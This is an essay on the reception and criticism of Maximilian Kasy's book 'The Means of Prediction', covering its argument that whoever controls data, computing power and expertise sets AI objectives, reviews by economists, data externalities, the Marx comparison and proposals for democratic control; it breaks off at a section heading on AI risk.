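# Reception and criticism of Maximilian Kasy's "The Means of Prediction"

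## What the book argues and who has reviewed it

Maximilian Kasy's *The Means of Prediction* (2025) is a book for general readers about artificial intelligence (AI) and the people who decide what it should do. Kasy is a professor of economics at Oxford with a background in mathematics and statistics, and he teaches the theory of machine learning to graduate students. He also studies pilot schemes for basic income and guaranteed jobs. The University of Chicago Press released the e-book on 4 November 2025, and Suhrkamp has since published a German translation. The subtitle, *How AI Really Works (and Who Benefits)*, describes the plan fairly well, since the book first explains the technology and then makes an argument about power based on that explanation.

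Kasy argues that the conflicts that matter in AI are between people. He criticizes a familiar story in which machines outgrow human intelligence, begin to improve themselves and eventually threaten human survival. The story, he says, makes the course of technology seem inevitable and distracts people from asking who wins and who loses as it develops. He finds versions of it in films such as *The Terminator*, in public warnings by Elon Musk and by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and in the academic work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

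### The argument step by step

Kasy begins by defining AI as the building of systems that make decisions automatically, with the aim of getting as much as possible of "some measurable reward". The reward, which he also calls the objective, is the quantity the system's builders want to maximize, such as clicks on advertisements. The definition covers not only chatbots but also software that screens job applicants or helps a court decide whether to hold a defendant before trial.

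The social media feed is one of Kasy's main examples. A company holds records of what past users saw and whether they clicked. Supervised learning means fitting a statistical model to past cases like these, where the outcome is known, in order to predict the outcome in new cases. A model overfits when it reproduces chance patterns in the past data as if they were rules, and underfits when its rule is too crude to fit the data. Testing the model only on the data it had learned from would encourage overfitting, so engineers hold some data back and keep the model that does best on those unseen cases, a procedure called cross-validation. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, also rest on prediction, since they predict the next word from the preceding ones.

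The forecast becomes a decision when the software uses it to rank posts, and someone must first choose what to rank for. Kasy writes that somebody must literally type into a computer: "This is the measure of reward that we care about." The passage also appears in *The story of humans versus machines*, Literary Hub's extract from the introduction. The mathematics gives no reason to rank for advertising clicks rather than, say, users' later judgement of whether they had spent their time well.

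Building an AI system takes data, computational infrastructure, technical expertise and energy. Kasy calls these resources the means of prediction, after Marx's means of production, and argues that whoever controls them sets the system's objective. In a capitalist society, those who control them are usually the owners of capital. He extends the point to anyone with power over others in criminal justice, education or medicine, and to the secret police of surveillance states.

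Their interests often differ from everyone else's. If outrage keeps people engaged and clicking, a feed that maximizes clicks will promote outrage, even if its engineers have made no mistakes. Giorgos Galanis, in Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025), blames such feeds for anxiety, lost sleep and distress about body image, especially among teenagers. Kasy adds two cases in which harmful choices are profitable. A hiring algorithm may systematically pass over applicants who are likely to have children or elderly relatives to look after, and an algorithm that sets health insurance rates may screen out people who are likely to fall chronically ill. In these cases the software harms people while successfully optimizing for its owners' goals, whereas computer scientists tend to treat harm as a sign that the software failed to optimize properly and needs better engineering.

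Kasy concludes that the people affected by algorithmic decisions should share control over the algorithms' objectives. He calls this democratic control, which for him includes collective decisions at work and across borders as well as those made by elected national governments. To bring it about, he looks to what he calls agents of change, groups that have a reason to alter the objectives and some leverage over the companies that set them. Unions can strike, consumers can boycott, journalists can embarrass a firm and judges can rule against it. He expects little from appeals to the conscience of engineers and managers, because their employers have to make a profit. He says he offers no detailed blueprint for the institutions that would result.

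In the later chapters, Kasy applies the question of who sets the objective to debates that usually leave it out. On fairness, he observes that economists and computer scientists often call a hiring algorithm biased against women only if hiring the woman would have been more profitable. He thinks this standard defends profit, though it is presented as defending women. On automation, he points out that a new technology can raise average output per worker and still lower wages, because wages follow the extra output from one more worker, not the average. He would therefore give workers a say in what workplace AI is for. On privacy, he doubts that individual rights over data can protect it, since a model learns patterns across people and one person's data help to predict another's behaviour. Others want each decision explained so that a rejected applicant can appeal, but he would rather have firms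 explain what the whole system maximizes.

Some steps of this argument are more secure than others. If one accepts the definition, it follows almost at once that somebody picks an objective. The next step, that control over four resources determines who picks it, is an empirical claim, and a plausible one for a company like Meta. The final step, to democratic control, also requires an ethical premise and a practical one. Kasy's ethical premise is that a society is good if it is good for the people in it, so one has to ask whose welfare counts and how to weigh one person's against another's. The practical premise is that ordinary people can understand AI well enough to deliberate about it. Kasy insists that they can, and accuses the technology industry of encouraging them to think otherwise. The primer therefore serves a political purpose, and its quality matters to the argument as well as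 to the reader's comfort.

### What the reviewers liked

The earliest dated review appeared on 10 October 2025, some weeks before the e-book, on *Diane Coyle's Blog* under the heading "The people's AI?" (Coyle, 2025). Coyle is a Cambridge economist who also wrote about AI as a machine for optimizing an objective in her book *Cogs and Monsters*. She calls the opening sections, on AI and on how economists think about social welfare, "very clear and useful" for anyone hazy about either. They were so introductory that she wondered who the book was for, but she decided that the public, and plenty of policymakers and politicians, know so little about the subject that they probably need such an introduction. She ends by saying that every official and politician "should be made to read" the book as they "chirrup about using AI in public services".

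Coyle also accepts much of the book's substance. She finds the case for collective control of data convincing, and prefers it to relying only on individual protections such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. She is less sure where AI is leading. For decades, policy economists have made choices that rested on predictions and produced winners and losers, and AI automates those choices and speeds them up. That might expose hidden assumptions and force a public argument about them, or it might hide them further because people presume the machine must be right. She writes that it could go either way, depending on her mood. The second possibility complicates Kasy's argument, because people can only contest an objective they know about.

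Barry Eichengreen, an economist at Berkeley, has praised *The Means of Prediction* twice, and the University of Chicago Press's page for the book carries both notices. In *Foreign Affairs*, he credits Kasy with explaining the workings of AI, its abilities and its limits clearly and briefly. He goes further in his notice for Smart Thinking Books, calling the explanation "the best one out there". In both, he describes the remedy as government regulation, which is narrower and more conventional than what Kasy proposes.

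The other reviews on the publisher's page are similar. The reviewer for *Choice*, a magazine that advises academic libraries on what to buy, calls the book accessible, finds its forecast of good and bad uses balanced, and rates it "Recommended". The reviewer also notes its wide range of examples, from personalized advertising to estimates of civilian casualties in military strikes. Ellsworth Toohey, writing in Boing Boing, thinks the book is a good place to start for anyone who wants to see how AI fits into economic and political power.

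*Nature*'s reviewer comes closest to explaining why the clarity matters, calling the book "an introductory crash course" and reporting Kasy's hope that basic literacy about prediction will help people tell genuine progress from corporate spin. The passage appears in *AI can supercharge inequality*, Briefly's digest of the review. An interviewer for the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality at the City University of New York, similarly observed that AI sounds simple when Kasy breaks it down, "and that's exactly his point".

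The repeated praise for the primer is some evidence of its quality, but less than the number of compliments suggests. Coyle and Eichengreen are professional economists who can vouch that the account is orderly and sound, but they already know what it means to maximize an objective, so they are not the readers who need Kasy to explain it clearly. Coyle's puzzlement about the book's audience hints at this difficulty. The praise also mostly concerns how well the primer explains things like how a feed predicts clicks, which is a different matter from choosing a better objective for the feed.

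In *Oxford-Ökonom*, a review for the German economics magazine *Surplus*, Hauser (2026) admires the book's methodical clarity but finds that it falls short as a critique of power.

Reviewers have emphasized different aspects of the book. Bryan Gardiner reviewed it with two other books on prediction in *The robots who predict the future* (2026), for *MIT Technology Review*. He focused on how prediction for profit affects the people it sorts, entrenching old prejudices, closing off life's possibilities and producing a "crueler, blander, more instrumentalized world". Spring Magazine's reviewer, writing from the left, skipped the chapters on fairness and privacy for lack of space and identified the one on explainability as Kasy's greatest contribution to progressive movements. The MIT economist David Autor, cited as Autor (2026) in the table below, praises the book for treating AI as a matter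 of political economy. The philosopher Juncheng Tao values the link between objectives, prediction and power, but also sets out limitations of the framework in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, cited as Tao (2026).

| Reviewer | Outlet | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle | Her blog, *The Enlightened Economist* | 10 October 2025 | Favourable; very clear, though the intended reader puzzled her |
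| Galanis | Jacobin | November 2025 | Favourable; shares the call for democratic control |
| Toohey | Boing Boing | By May 2026 | Favourable; a good starting point |
| Unnamed | *Nature* (digest in Briefly) | 2025 or 2026 | Presents it as a useful introduction |
| Gardiner | *MIT Technology Review* | 18 February 2026 | Sympathetic; shares the alarm about prediction for profit |
| Eichengreen | *Foreign Affairs* | By May 2026 | Favourable; clear and concise |
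| Unnamed | *Choice* | By May 2026 | "Recommended" |
| Autor | *Journal of Economic Literature* | March 2026 (manuscript) | Very favourable, with a few open questions |
| Tao | *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* | May 2026 | Values the framework but finds limits to it |
| Unnamed | Spring Magazine | 2025 or 2026 | Favourable, above all on explainability |
| Hauser | *Surplus* | 17 August 2026 | Mixed; clear in method, weaker on power |

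### Endorsements and selected praise

The table omits three well-known endorsers because the publisher's page quotes them without naming an outlet. Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, calls the book fantastic and its message simple but powerful. Kate Crawford, who wrote *Atlas of AI*, commends it as bold and accessible. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, recommends it as an excellent introduction to how power struggles and ideologies shape technology, and warns that the current course will probably lead to "ruin rather than abundance". These endorsements carry less weight than independent reviews.

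Two of the three endorsers also appear in the book. In the preface, Kasy thanks Acemoglu, among some forty people, for ideas, criticism or help, and in an early chapter he cites Crawford as one of the critics whose concerns he hopes to build on. Such connections are ordinary in academic life and don't cast doubt on the endorsers' sincerity, but they mean that neither should be counted as an outside judge.

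The publisher's page also quotes the reviews selectively. It includes Coyle's wish that officials would read the book but omits her remark about how introductory it is. It quotes Autor's praise but cuts his warning that the prescriptions "will not sit easily with many readers". Another ellipsis replaces his reminder that Kasy is not alone in this focus, since Acemoglu and Simon Johnson had already put political economy at the centre of the AI debate in *Power and Progress* (2023).

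Kasy's list, *Reviews and media coverage*, links to *Nature*, Jacobin, Coyle's blog and the alumni newsletter of Kasy's university. Neither the list nor the publisher's page includes the reviews by Tao or Hauser, who express the plainest reservations. Both reviews appeared in May 2026 or later, so timing alone may explain their absence.

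## Whether AI needs more than the market test

In his review in the *Journal of Economic Literature* (2026, volume 64, number 2), Autor warmly praises Kasy's book but raises the objection that a believer in free markets would make. Firms use data, computers, expertise and energy to make many kinds of products, and customers can refuse to buy the ones they dislike. Autor asks why AI should need a political economy when breakfast cereal does not. He finds two replies in the book. One compares AI firms' use of data with the enclosure of common land, and the other concerns what one person's data reveal about everyone else.

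A simpler reply, which Autor does not use, is that the market test protects people who can take their money elsewhere, and many of the people whom AI affects are not its customers. A job applicant cannot choose the hiring software an employer buys, and a defendant cannot choose the software a court uses to rate how dangerous he is. Kasy (2026) makes a similar point in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, a policy brief that extends the book's argument, when he writes that the lack of market remedies is most glaring in predictive incarceration and warfare. Social media is a harder case for this reply, because users choose the app even though advertisers pay for it.

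### Enclosure

Enclosure turned land that villagers had used in common into private property, which enriched large landowners and impoverished small farmers. In Kasy's analogy, AI firms are now enclosing creative works, personal information and the traces people leave online. Autor thinks this answers the cereal objection brilliantly, because it shows that AI involves a "unilateral reallocation of property rights" as well as ordinary buying and selling. For decades people contributed to Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Overflow without pay, and hardly anyone imagined that a company could process all of those contributions and make money from them.

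Autor anticipates the objection that nobody has fenced off the data, which are "right there, just where we left them". He considers this nominally true but meaningless in practice, because models trained on the data seem poised to displace the illustrators, translators, reporters and musicians who produced them.

His answer changes the complaint, however. A villager lost the use of the common, whereas an illustrator still has her drawings and rival firms can download the same web pages. She stands to lose customers, but a market is supposed to let a cheaper competitor take them. She can still object that the competitor built its product from her work without paying her. That is a serious grievance, but the obvious remedies are copyright and licence fees, which an economist who likes markets could happily accept. The analogy works better for records that platforms keep from competitors, such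 as what each user saw and clicked.

Autor also concedes that enclosure boosted farm output, and he expects that AI too may bring vast benefits. He objects to how enclosure distributed the gains and to the near absence of any democratic process. The analogy therefore supports a complaint about who gains and who decides, but it gives no reason to think that society as a whole would be poorer if firms kept control.

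Economists disagree about automation in much the same way. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Acemoglu, who endorsed Kasy's book. The conversation is not about the book but covers some of the same ground. Cowen credits automation with the prosperity since the Industrial Revolution, and thinks it hardly a tragedy that labour's share of American income has slipped from 62 to 60 per cent, counting pay in company shares. Acemoglu answers that industrial robots lowered the wages of people who did jobs like welding and painting. He attributes much of the post-war growth in wages to new kinds of work that appeared alongside automation. Both could be right, since a technology can raise total income while making some people worse off. Kasy's ethical premise requires weighing those losses against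 the gains, so he could not judge a technology by total income alone.

### What one person's data reveal about others

The argument from data externalities is the stronger of the two replies. The term refers to Kasy's point that one person's data help predict others' behavior. Autor adds that each of us is "close to a redundant data point" for predicting our own behavior, because the model can learn nearly as much about us from people who resemble us.

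An invented example shows how little one person can change by withholding data. An insurer finds that 100 buyers of a sleep tracker claim £800 a year on average, and it charges everyone who owns the tracker £800. One buyer, whose own claims came to £1,000, refuses to share her records. The total falls from £80,000 to £79,000, and the average over the remaining 99 people is about £798. If the insurer can see that she bought the tracker, it will still charge her about £798. She has kept her medical history private, and she and the other owners each save about £2.

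Stronger privacy technology does not solve this problem and may make it worse, as Kasy explains in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*. Differential privacy methods add randomness to what a database releases, so that an outsider can hardly tell whether any particular person is in it. This removes almost all the personal risk of sharing data. Kasy imagines job applicants who would rather not tell employers that they plan to have children. In a differentially private survey, each can answer safely because individual answers stay hidden. But the employer still learns how those plans relate to facts it can already see about applicants, and it can use that pattern to screen out likely parents, including people who never answered the survey.

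The applicants would have done better if they had all kept quiet, but no single applicant had a reason to. Kasy compares the situation to carbon emissions, where individually negligible contributions may be catastrophic together. On this view, introducing differential privacy can be like subsidizing emissions to compensate people for climate change.

### Taxes, liability and competition law

The comparison with carbon suggests a tax, which is economists' usual answer to emissions, but Kasy's essay does not consider one. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a uniform tax makes sense. The harm from medical records, however, depends on how they are used. They might help a doctor find a treatment or help an insurer turn away the sick, and a tax on collecting data would discourage both. A tax on harmful uses alone would work better, but it would first require a collective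 decision about which uses are harmful.

Liability works best where the law has made that decision. If a statute forbids employers to reject applicants because they are likely to become parents, a court can fine a firm whose software does so. Violations are hard to detect, since a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection and the pattern appears only across thousands of applications. A regulator with the power to audit hiring software could look for that pattern. Where the law permits such a practice, as it may for some kinds of insurance pricing, there are no grounds to sue.

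In the policy brief, Kasy discusses another problem, which competition law deals with. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, even if they dislike its surveillance. Kasy calls such platforms "artificial natural monopolies" because their owners deliberately stop users from reaching people on rival networks. Phone companies connect calls to each other's customers, so a caller can change provider without losing touch with anyone. Kasy himself suggests a market-friendly remedy, which is to legally require social networks to connect their users in the same way. A feed with a bad objective would then face something much closer to the market test that cereal faces.

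More competition would not remove data externalities, though, and might make them worse. Suppose that the insurer in the invented example also covers 100 people without the tracker, who claim £600 on average. It could charge all 200 people £700. A rival could then win the people without trackers by offering them £600, which would leave the first insurer with customers who cost £800 each. Competition pushes both firms to sort people by predicted cost. The buyers without trackers gain £100 each and the others lose £100, and an economist might defend this as fairer pricing. Someone who wanted insurance to spread the cost of bad luck would disagree, and neither the market nor the mathematics of externalities will resolve that dispute.

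Autor moves quickly from the failure of individual rights over data to the claim that collective governance is required. The argument supports collective rules about how firms may use predictions, but an ordinary legislature could write many of them. It does not show that the people described by the data should themselves choose each system's objective, as Kasy ultimately wants. The gap between such legislation and Kasy's proposal is narrower in practice than it sounds because, as Tao points out, the book counts antitrust, privacy, intellectual property and antidiscrimination law among the existing means of changing who controls AI.

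### Whether the argument is specific to AI

Autor asks whether Kasy's case concerns AI in particular or concentrated corporate power in general, and says that Kasy "does not fully address that question". Autor's own answer is that AI is a form of enclosure, because the internet is a commons that millions of unpaid people built. But online platforms were profiting from unpaid contributions long before companies trained chatbots on them.

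Data externalities offer a better reason for treating AI separately. Tucker (2017), an economist at MIT, argued that the main new privacy issue with AI is that data can persist, serve new purposes and spill over onto other people. In his privacy essay, Kasy says that a bureaucracy that applies a fixed rule to each person's own file creates no data externality. By that test, the argument covers an insurer's old-fashioned mortality table but not a means-tested benefit with a published income limit. Its subject is statistical prediction, which is narrower than corporate power and older than AI, though AI has made it practical almost everywhere.

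Cowen raised a related challenge with Acemoglu in Conversations with Tyler. Publishers and the printing press spread Marx and Lenin, which Cowen thinks did far more harm than social media has, yet liberals defend a free press. He asked why algorithms should be treated differently. Acemoglu replied that people had learned to live with books, whereas an algorithm can detect one person's weakness and exploit it. He would have feeds show posts from friends and outlets the user has chosen, in chronological order. His answer depends on prediction about individuals, as Kasy's does, but he allows that education and social norms might catch up within about ten years, and says he might then change his mind.

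### The missing market-oriented reviews

No review of Kasy's book has been found from the Cato Institute, Reason, the Mercatus Center or Econlib, where one would expect an economist to seriously argue the cereal objection. As of May 2026, neither the publisher's page nor Kasy's own list included a market-oriented outlet.

Others have made similar arguments without mentioning Kasy. In the Cato Weekly Podcast's *AI: Must We Act Now?*, the economist John Cochrane disputes a letter in which prominent economists urged governments to "steer" AI. Mangu-Ward (2026) criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders in *No One Can Control the Future*, published in Reason, the libertarian magazine she edits.

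Companies use general-purpose AI in countless ways, and Cowen asked Acemoglu whether a regulator was supposed to inspect each one and decide if it helps workers. Acemoglu said that he had never argued for that and would rather change the aspirations of technology entrepreneurs, with public policy in a supporting role. Cowen's question is harder for Kasy, who expects little from appeals to managers' consciences and so can hardly give the same answer.

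### Open models and concentrated control

Kasy's policy brief explains why he expects a few firms to dominate. He gives AI a production function, the economist's term for the relation between inputs and output. For a language model, the output is how well it predicts the next word, and researchers measure the errors as a quantity called loss. Kasy cites a formula that a team at Google DeepMind proposed in 2022:

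L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because language is partly unpredictable. The small exponents mean diminishing returns. Halving the part of the loss due to the model's limited size takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the part due to limited data takes about twelve times as much text.

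Kasy infers that a firm could not win the race with clever algorithms alone and would have to buy data and computing power on a massive scale. He reports that OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion by February 2026 and had spent much of it on computing. He thinks this has made it impossible for non-commercial institutions to compete.

Yet diminishing returns also help followers. A model with a tenth of the parameters has slightly more than twice the error due to model size, and may still be good enough for many customers. The $57.9 billion is also the total that one company had raised, so it is a poor measure of what a rival would need to train a single competitive model.

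Cowen asked Acemoglu why anyone should worry about AI centralizing power when large American companies were already using open-source models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models often came from China and by some accounts trailed the best proprietary ones by only nine months. Cowen expects the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu was undecided. He gave about a 30 per cent chance (a number he admitted making up) that the profits would go to chip makers or to firms that build applications, partly because competitors find it increasingly easy to copy a leading model. But he also pointed to the huge valuations of the leading companies and the rivalry between the United States and China as signs that many people expect, rightly or wrongly, that the winner will take nearly everything.

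If American companies use open-source models as widely as Cowen says, that weakens Kasy's claim that a handful of companies control AI, at least for language models. A firm that downloads such a model can retrain it without asking the developer. But someone still has to pay to train the original model, and if copying wipes out the leading developers' profits, they may spend less on the next one. Downloading a model also doesn't give a firm the records of individual behaviour, such as Meta's click histories, that Kasy thinks matter most in the contested uses of AI.

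Open models are much weaker evidence against Kasy's claim that the people affected have no say. They let more companies choose an objective, but each company can still choose profit. If a delivery platform replaces a Californian model with a Chinese one, its couriers gain no control over the software that assigns their work.

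## The comparison with Marx and the case for democratic control

Karl Marx traced the power of one class over another to ownership of the means of production, such as land, factories and machines. People who owned none of these had to work for the owners, who kept the revenue left after wages and other costs. Kasy applies the same reasoning to the means of prediction. He told the Stone Center that the title was "one of my better shower thoughts". He and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe had already used the phrase for a 2021 essay in Boston Review's *Redesigning AI*, where they urged readers to think harder about who controls data and algorithms.

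Kasy borrows concepts from Marx as well as a phrase. Marx used "primitive accumulation" for the ways early capitalists acquired property outside the market, and Kasy applies the term to AI firms that take other people's writing and pictures without permission. His account of ideology is also close to Marx's. In his slides for the book, Kasy defines ideology as passing off one group's interests as everyone's, human choices as necessities, and social relationships as technical ones. One of his examples is the claim that if we don't build a technology, China will.

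### Welfare economics under a Marxian title

The method comes from mainstream economics. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, an academic chapter that preceded the book, judges technologies with a social welfare function, which combines the welfare of individuals into a single measure. For a small change in technology or policy, he writes:

dF = Σ ωᵢ · dVᵢ

dF is the change in social welfare, dVᵢ is what person i gains or loses, and ωᵢ is a welfare weight, or how much an extra pound for that person matters. Suppose a change to a delivery platform's scheduling software saves 1,000 customers £1 each and costs 40 couriers £20 each. Society gains £200 if every pound counts equally, but loses the equivalent of £600 if a courier's pound counts double.

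Kasy comes nearer to Marx when he runs the calculation backwards, starting from the choices a society makes and working out which weights would justify them. He suggests that these weights measure "effective social power". A society that approves the new scheduling software, for example, acts as if a pound for a courier mattered less than 1.25 times as much as a pound for a customer. But the weights only measure how little power the couriers have, whereas Marx's theory of class was meant to explain why they have so little.

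Kasy and Marx use the word "surplus" differently. Kasy writes in his policy brief that platforms use individual predictions to extract all the "consumer or worker surplus". If a courier would accept as little as £6 for a delivery but receives £8, her surplus is £2, and software that can predict her minimum will offer her £6. Marx's surplus value is the value that workers add minus their wages, so an owner can take it without making predictions about individuals. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Not Inevitable*, a podcast interview, Kasy says that an asset gives its owner both income and a right of control, and that the book concentrates on control.

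A reader can therefore accept Kasy's argument while rejecting most of Marx. Kasy says that his welfare framework suits both radicals and conservatives. But it excludes libertarians, who consider any outcome just if it came about through private property, contracts and voluntary exchange.

### Readings from the left

In Jacobin, Galanis accepts the comparison with Marx outright. He describes AI as a battleground on which algorithms serve the owners of technology rather than the working class, and thinks AI will serve society only if people seize democratic control of the means of prediction. The publisher's page for Kasy's book includes another passage, where Galanis calls AI both "a social relation" and "an instrument of class power" that people could retool for collective ends.

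Those two descriptions point to different remedies. An instrument serves whoever controls it, so a new owner could give it a better objective. But a new objective would not change the relation between a courier and a platform if the platform still hired, paid and dismissed her as before. Kasy mostly treats AI as an instrument, since he holds that the same predictions can serve very different ends. The conflicts he describes also do not always follow class lines. In the scheduling example, many of the customers who save £1 may be wage earners themselves.

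Spring Magazine's reviewer was pleasantly surprised that such a critique came from an Oxford economist who used to teach at Harvard, and wants the book on every radical's reading list. The reviewer finds a framework for action in it, though not a guidebook for modern Luddites. Once workers know what a system is designed to achieve and what information it uses, they can hope to take control of it from capital. That gives a union something specific to demand from an employer. It helps less with winning those demands, and the reviewer names no campaign that has tried this approach.

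Hauser begins with the "Fragment on Machines", a passage in Marx's notebooks of the 1850s. In it, Marx imagined that machines built on society's shared knowledge would free people from necessary work. Workers would only watch over the process and would have time to develop as individuals. Hauser writes that AI seems to be doing the opposite.

Hauser's verdict is that the book falls short as a critique of power. A Marxist could defend this verdict by arguing that the welfare weights measure power but don't explain it. Kasy could answer that control of the four resources explains it. The strength of this answer depends on how closely those resources resemble a factory.

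### How far the analogy holds

Data differs from factory machinery because many firms can use copies of it at once. If workers take over a factory, the old owner has to stop production, but if a public body obtained a copy of Meta's click records, Meta could go on using the originals to rank its feed for advertising clicks. This weakens Kasy's conclusion in the 2024 chapter that democratic control of objectives requires democratic control of data and computing infrastructure, since sharing the data would not change Meta's objective. A law about what feeds may maximize could change the objective without moving any data, much as the Factory Acts of Marx's day shortened working hours while the owners kept their factories. Computing power fits the analogy with Marx better, because a chip running one company's job cannot run another's at the same time.

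Expertise is the means of prediction that fits the comparison with Marx worst. Marx's workers owned only their ability to work, but in AI that ability is itself one of the means of prediction. As Tao explains, building a successful model takes practical experience and much trial and error, and this gives technical staff bargaining power, since they can strike or take their skill to a competitor. The owners of capital therefore have less control over AI than the title implies. This counts against Kasy's diagnosis, but it helps his remedy only if the engineers want what the public wants. Highly paid staff with shares in the company may prefer the present objective.

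Most people who supply data are not employees. A Facebook user earns no wage and shares no workplace with other users, and because of data externalities she achieves almost nothing by withholding her own records. Kasy's ethical conclusion is largely unaffected, because he would give people a say because a decision affects them, whether or not they helped to build the software. A rejected job applicant therefore has as good a claim as an engineer. But the difference makes the book's title misleading, since Marx's "means of production" belonged to a theory about labour. It also makes organizing harder. Marx expected factories to bring workers together, whereas Kasy concedes to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity that consumers usually have nothing like a union.

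Governments also control data, computers and experts, and they may use them for purposes that have little to do with profit. An immigration agency, for example, might try to maximize the number of people it deports. This example is consistent with Kasy's general claim, because the agency still picks the objective, but it weakens his strategy, because a boycott cannot cut the revenue of a tax-funded agency.

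State power is also part of the reason Kasy doesn't call for nationalization. The podcast's host suggested that Marx and Engels might now want public ownership of the means of prediction. Kasy replied that state control was not necessarily the goal, and that nobody needed to "go out today and nationalize X and Open AI". He would rather build democratic control piece by piece than give the government of the day control of AI.

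The American left has been debating the same question. Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he was preparing a plan to put 50 per cent of the largest AI firms into public ownership. According to Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), elites could keep control of the technology even under public ownership unless that ownership were democratic. Kasy draws the same distinction between public and democratic ownership, though the article makes a general argument and is not commenting on him.

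### Leverage over profits

In Kasy's account, agents of change need interests, values and strategic leverage. He assumes that private companies maximize profit, an assumption he says mainstream economists, neoliberals and left-wing theorists all share. If this assumption is right, outsiders can change a company's objective only by making its present one less profitable.

Suppose a platform earns an extra £10 million a year by ranking posts for clicks. Campaigners threaten a boycott with a one-in-four chance of costing the platform £30 million, an expected loss of £7.5 million, so the platform does better to ignore them. If its engineers also threaten a strike with an expected cost of £4 million, the total expected loss rises to £11.5 million and the platform does better to change the feed. Kasy cites the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci on the need for such coalitions when no group is strong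 enough alone.

The people with the strongest interest in change often have the least leverage. Kasy's policy brief describes workers in countries such as Venezuela and Kenya who spend their days reading descriptions of violence and abuse to train chatbots to avoid such content. Their pay is low and their jobs are insecure, so they could lose their livelihood if they went on strike. Partly for this reason, Kasy proposes an unconditional basic income in the podcast. He admits that many union activists distrust the idea, but asks them to think of it as an unlimited, tax-funded strike fund.

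Such pressure still leaves the company in charge, and the company can look for the smallest concession that ends the boycott. Kasy therefore sees pressure as a short- and medium-term task, and wants laws and institutions to follow. He would begin by requiring companies to disclose what their systems maximize, just as they must already publish financial accounts. The harder step is co-determination, which would give the people affected a share in the decision.

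### Citizens' councils and delegated votes

The book leaves the design of such institutions open, and in the policy brief Kasy calls developing them "the main task for our future". His diagnosis could still be correct, but he dismisses markets and individual data rights as inadequate, so he needs some reason to think that democratic control would do better. He sketches two arrangements.

Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot, as courts choose juries. A random and representative group of stakeholders would meet regularly, study an issue, debate it and decide. Kasy cites ancient Athens and modern Ireland as precedents. In Ireland, by his account, 100 randomly selected people spent a year hearing all sides on questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage, and recommended liberal reforms. But Irish voters made the final decisions in referendums. A council on Facebook's feed could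 only advise the company unless a legislature made the council's decisions binding.

In a liquid democracy, everyone may vote on every important question or delegate the vote to someone else, who may pass it on. If Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts three votes. Autor adds that voters can delegate their vote in a single policy area and take it back at any time. Ann could delegate her vote on privacy to Carla and still vote on wages herself.

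Under both arrangements, the result depends on who counts as a stakeholder, and the policy brief gives no rule for deciding that. Either choice can give the wrong result by the standard of Kasy's own welfare economics. The change in the scheduling example affects 1,000 customers and 40 couriers. If they all vote for their own interests, the customers win easily, even if a courier's pound counts double and the change makes society worse off. A representative council of 26 drawn by lot would have the same proportions, with 25 customers and one courier. If only the couriers vote, they block the change, even if every pound counts equally and society would have gained.

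Deliberation might help, because the courier could tell the council what she would lose from the change, and some customers might then give up their £1. Kasy also values self-determination as a goal in itself. The example doesn't refute that argument, but the argument leaves open how to divide the votes between customers and couriers.

### Whether democracy is up to the task

Autor warns that Kasy's appeals to representative democracy may draw "derisive eyerolls", given the state of Western democracies. He believes voters are competent to judge AI policy, since nobody has to be an automotive engineer to vote on who has the right of way at a crossing. He also points out that Kasy wants much more than existing elections, including democracy in workplaces and schools, and perhaps arrangements in which politicians are no longer a separate class from voters.

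The Stone Center's interviewer asked Kasy how anyone could reach agreement in such polarized times. He granted that it would be hard to agree on whether Facebook should show more pro-Trump advertisements or do more fact-checking. He expects less partisanship when people discuss the software in their own workplace, school or police department, and he thinks real influence over such decisions might even reduce polarization.

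This is plausible for a team of ten deciding which of their tasks to automate. It is more doubtful for police patrols, which can divide a town as bitterly as a national issue. Local bodies also tend to buy their software, so a school board can refuse a product but may not be able to change what it maximizes. The largest systems, such as Facebook's feed, would need national or international rules, which depend on the legislatures that provoke the eyerolls.

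Tao argues that generative AI may shape what citizens believe and whom they trust before they deliberate about AI, because it can produce persuasive text, fake images and video, personalized misinformation and artificial companions. He concludes that societies must protect the conditions for democracy as well as extend democratic control. He does not measure how much damage generative AI has done so far, but Kasy's own examples support his concern. The policy brief says that feeds built for engagement arguably undermine public deliberation, and it describes how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok came to produce far-right and antisemitic posts regularly.

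Kasy's remedy thus relies on a public debate that the technology may already be distorting. He sketches two arrangements, citizens' councils and liquid democracy. Council members can meet in person and question witnesses from every side, which partly protects them from the influence of online content. Liquid democracy offers far less protection because people would often choose their delegates based on what they had seen in a feed. For example, if a platform's users voted on how it should rank posts, the platform would still be ranking the posts of everyone seeking their votes.

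## Whether AI's dangers come only from its owners' goals

A citizens' council can choose what a feed should maximize, but the choice only helps if the software behaves as the council expects. Kasy thinks AI usually does what its owners want. When it harms people, Kasy writes in the book's introduction, the problem is usually that the algorithm pursued a goal that suited people like Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg better than it suited everyone else, not that it "did not perfectly optimize".

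Kasy changes the meaning of value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Computer scientists such as Stuart Russell at Berkeley describe a gap between what a machine pursues and what humans want, whereas Kasy, in slides from 2023, describes one between the people who control an algorithm and the rest of society.

The word "usually" allows that machines may sometimes go wrong. Kasy is much less open to that possibility when he discusses existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An interviewer for the Stone Center (2025) asked him whether there was any chance of facing something like HAL or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *The Terminator*. He replied, "I don't think so," and explained that the technology is all optimization and "ultimately, it's all about a number that some human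 picks".

### Boomers and doomers

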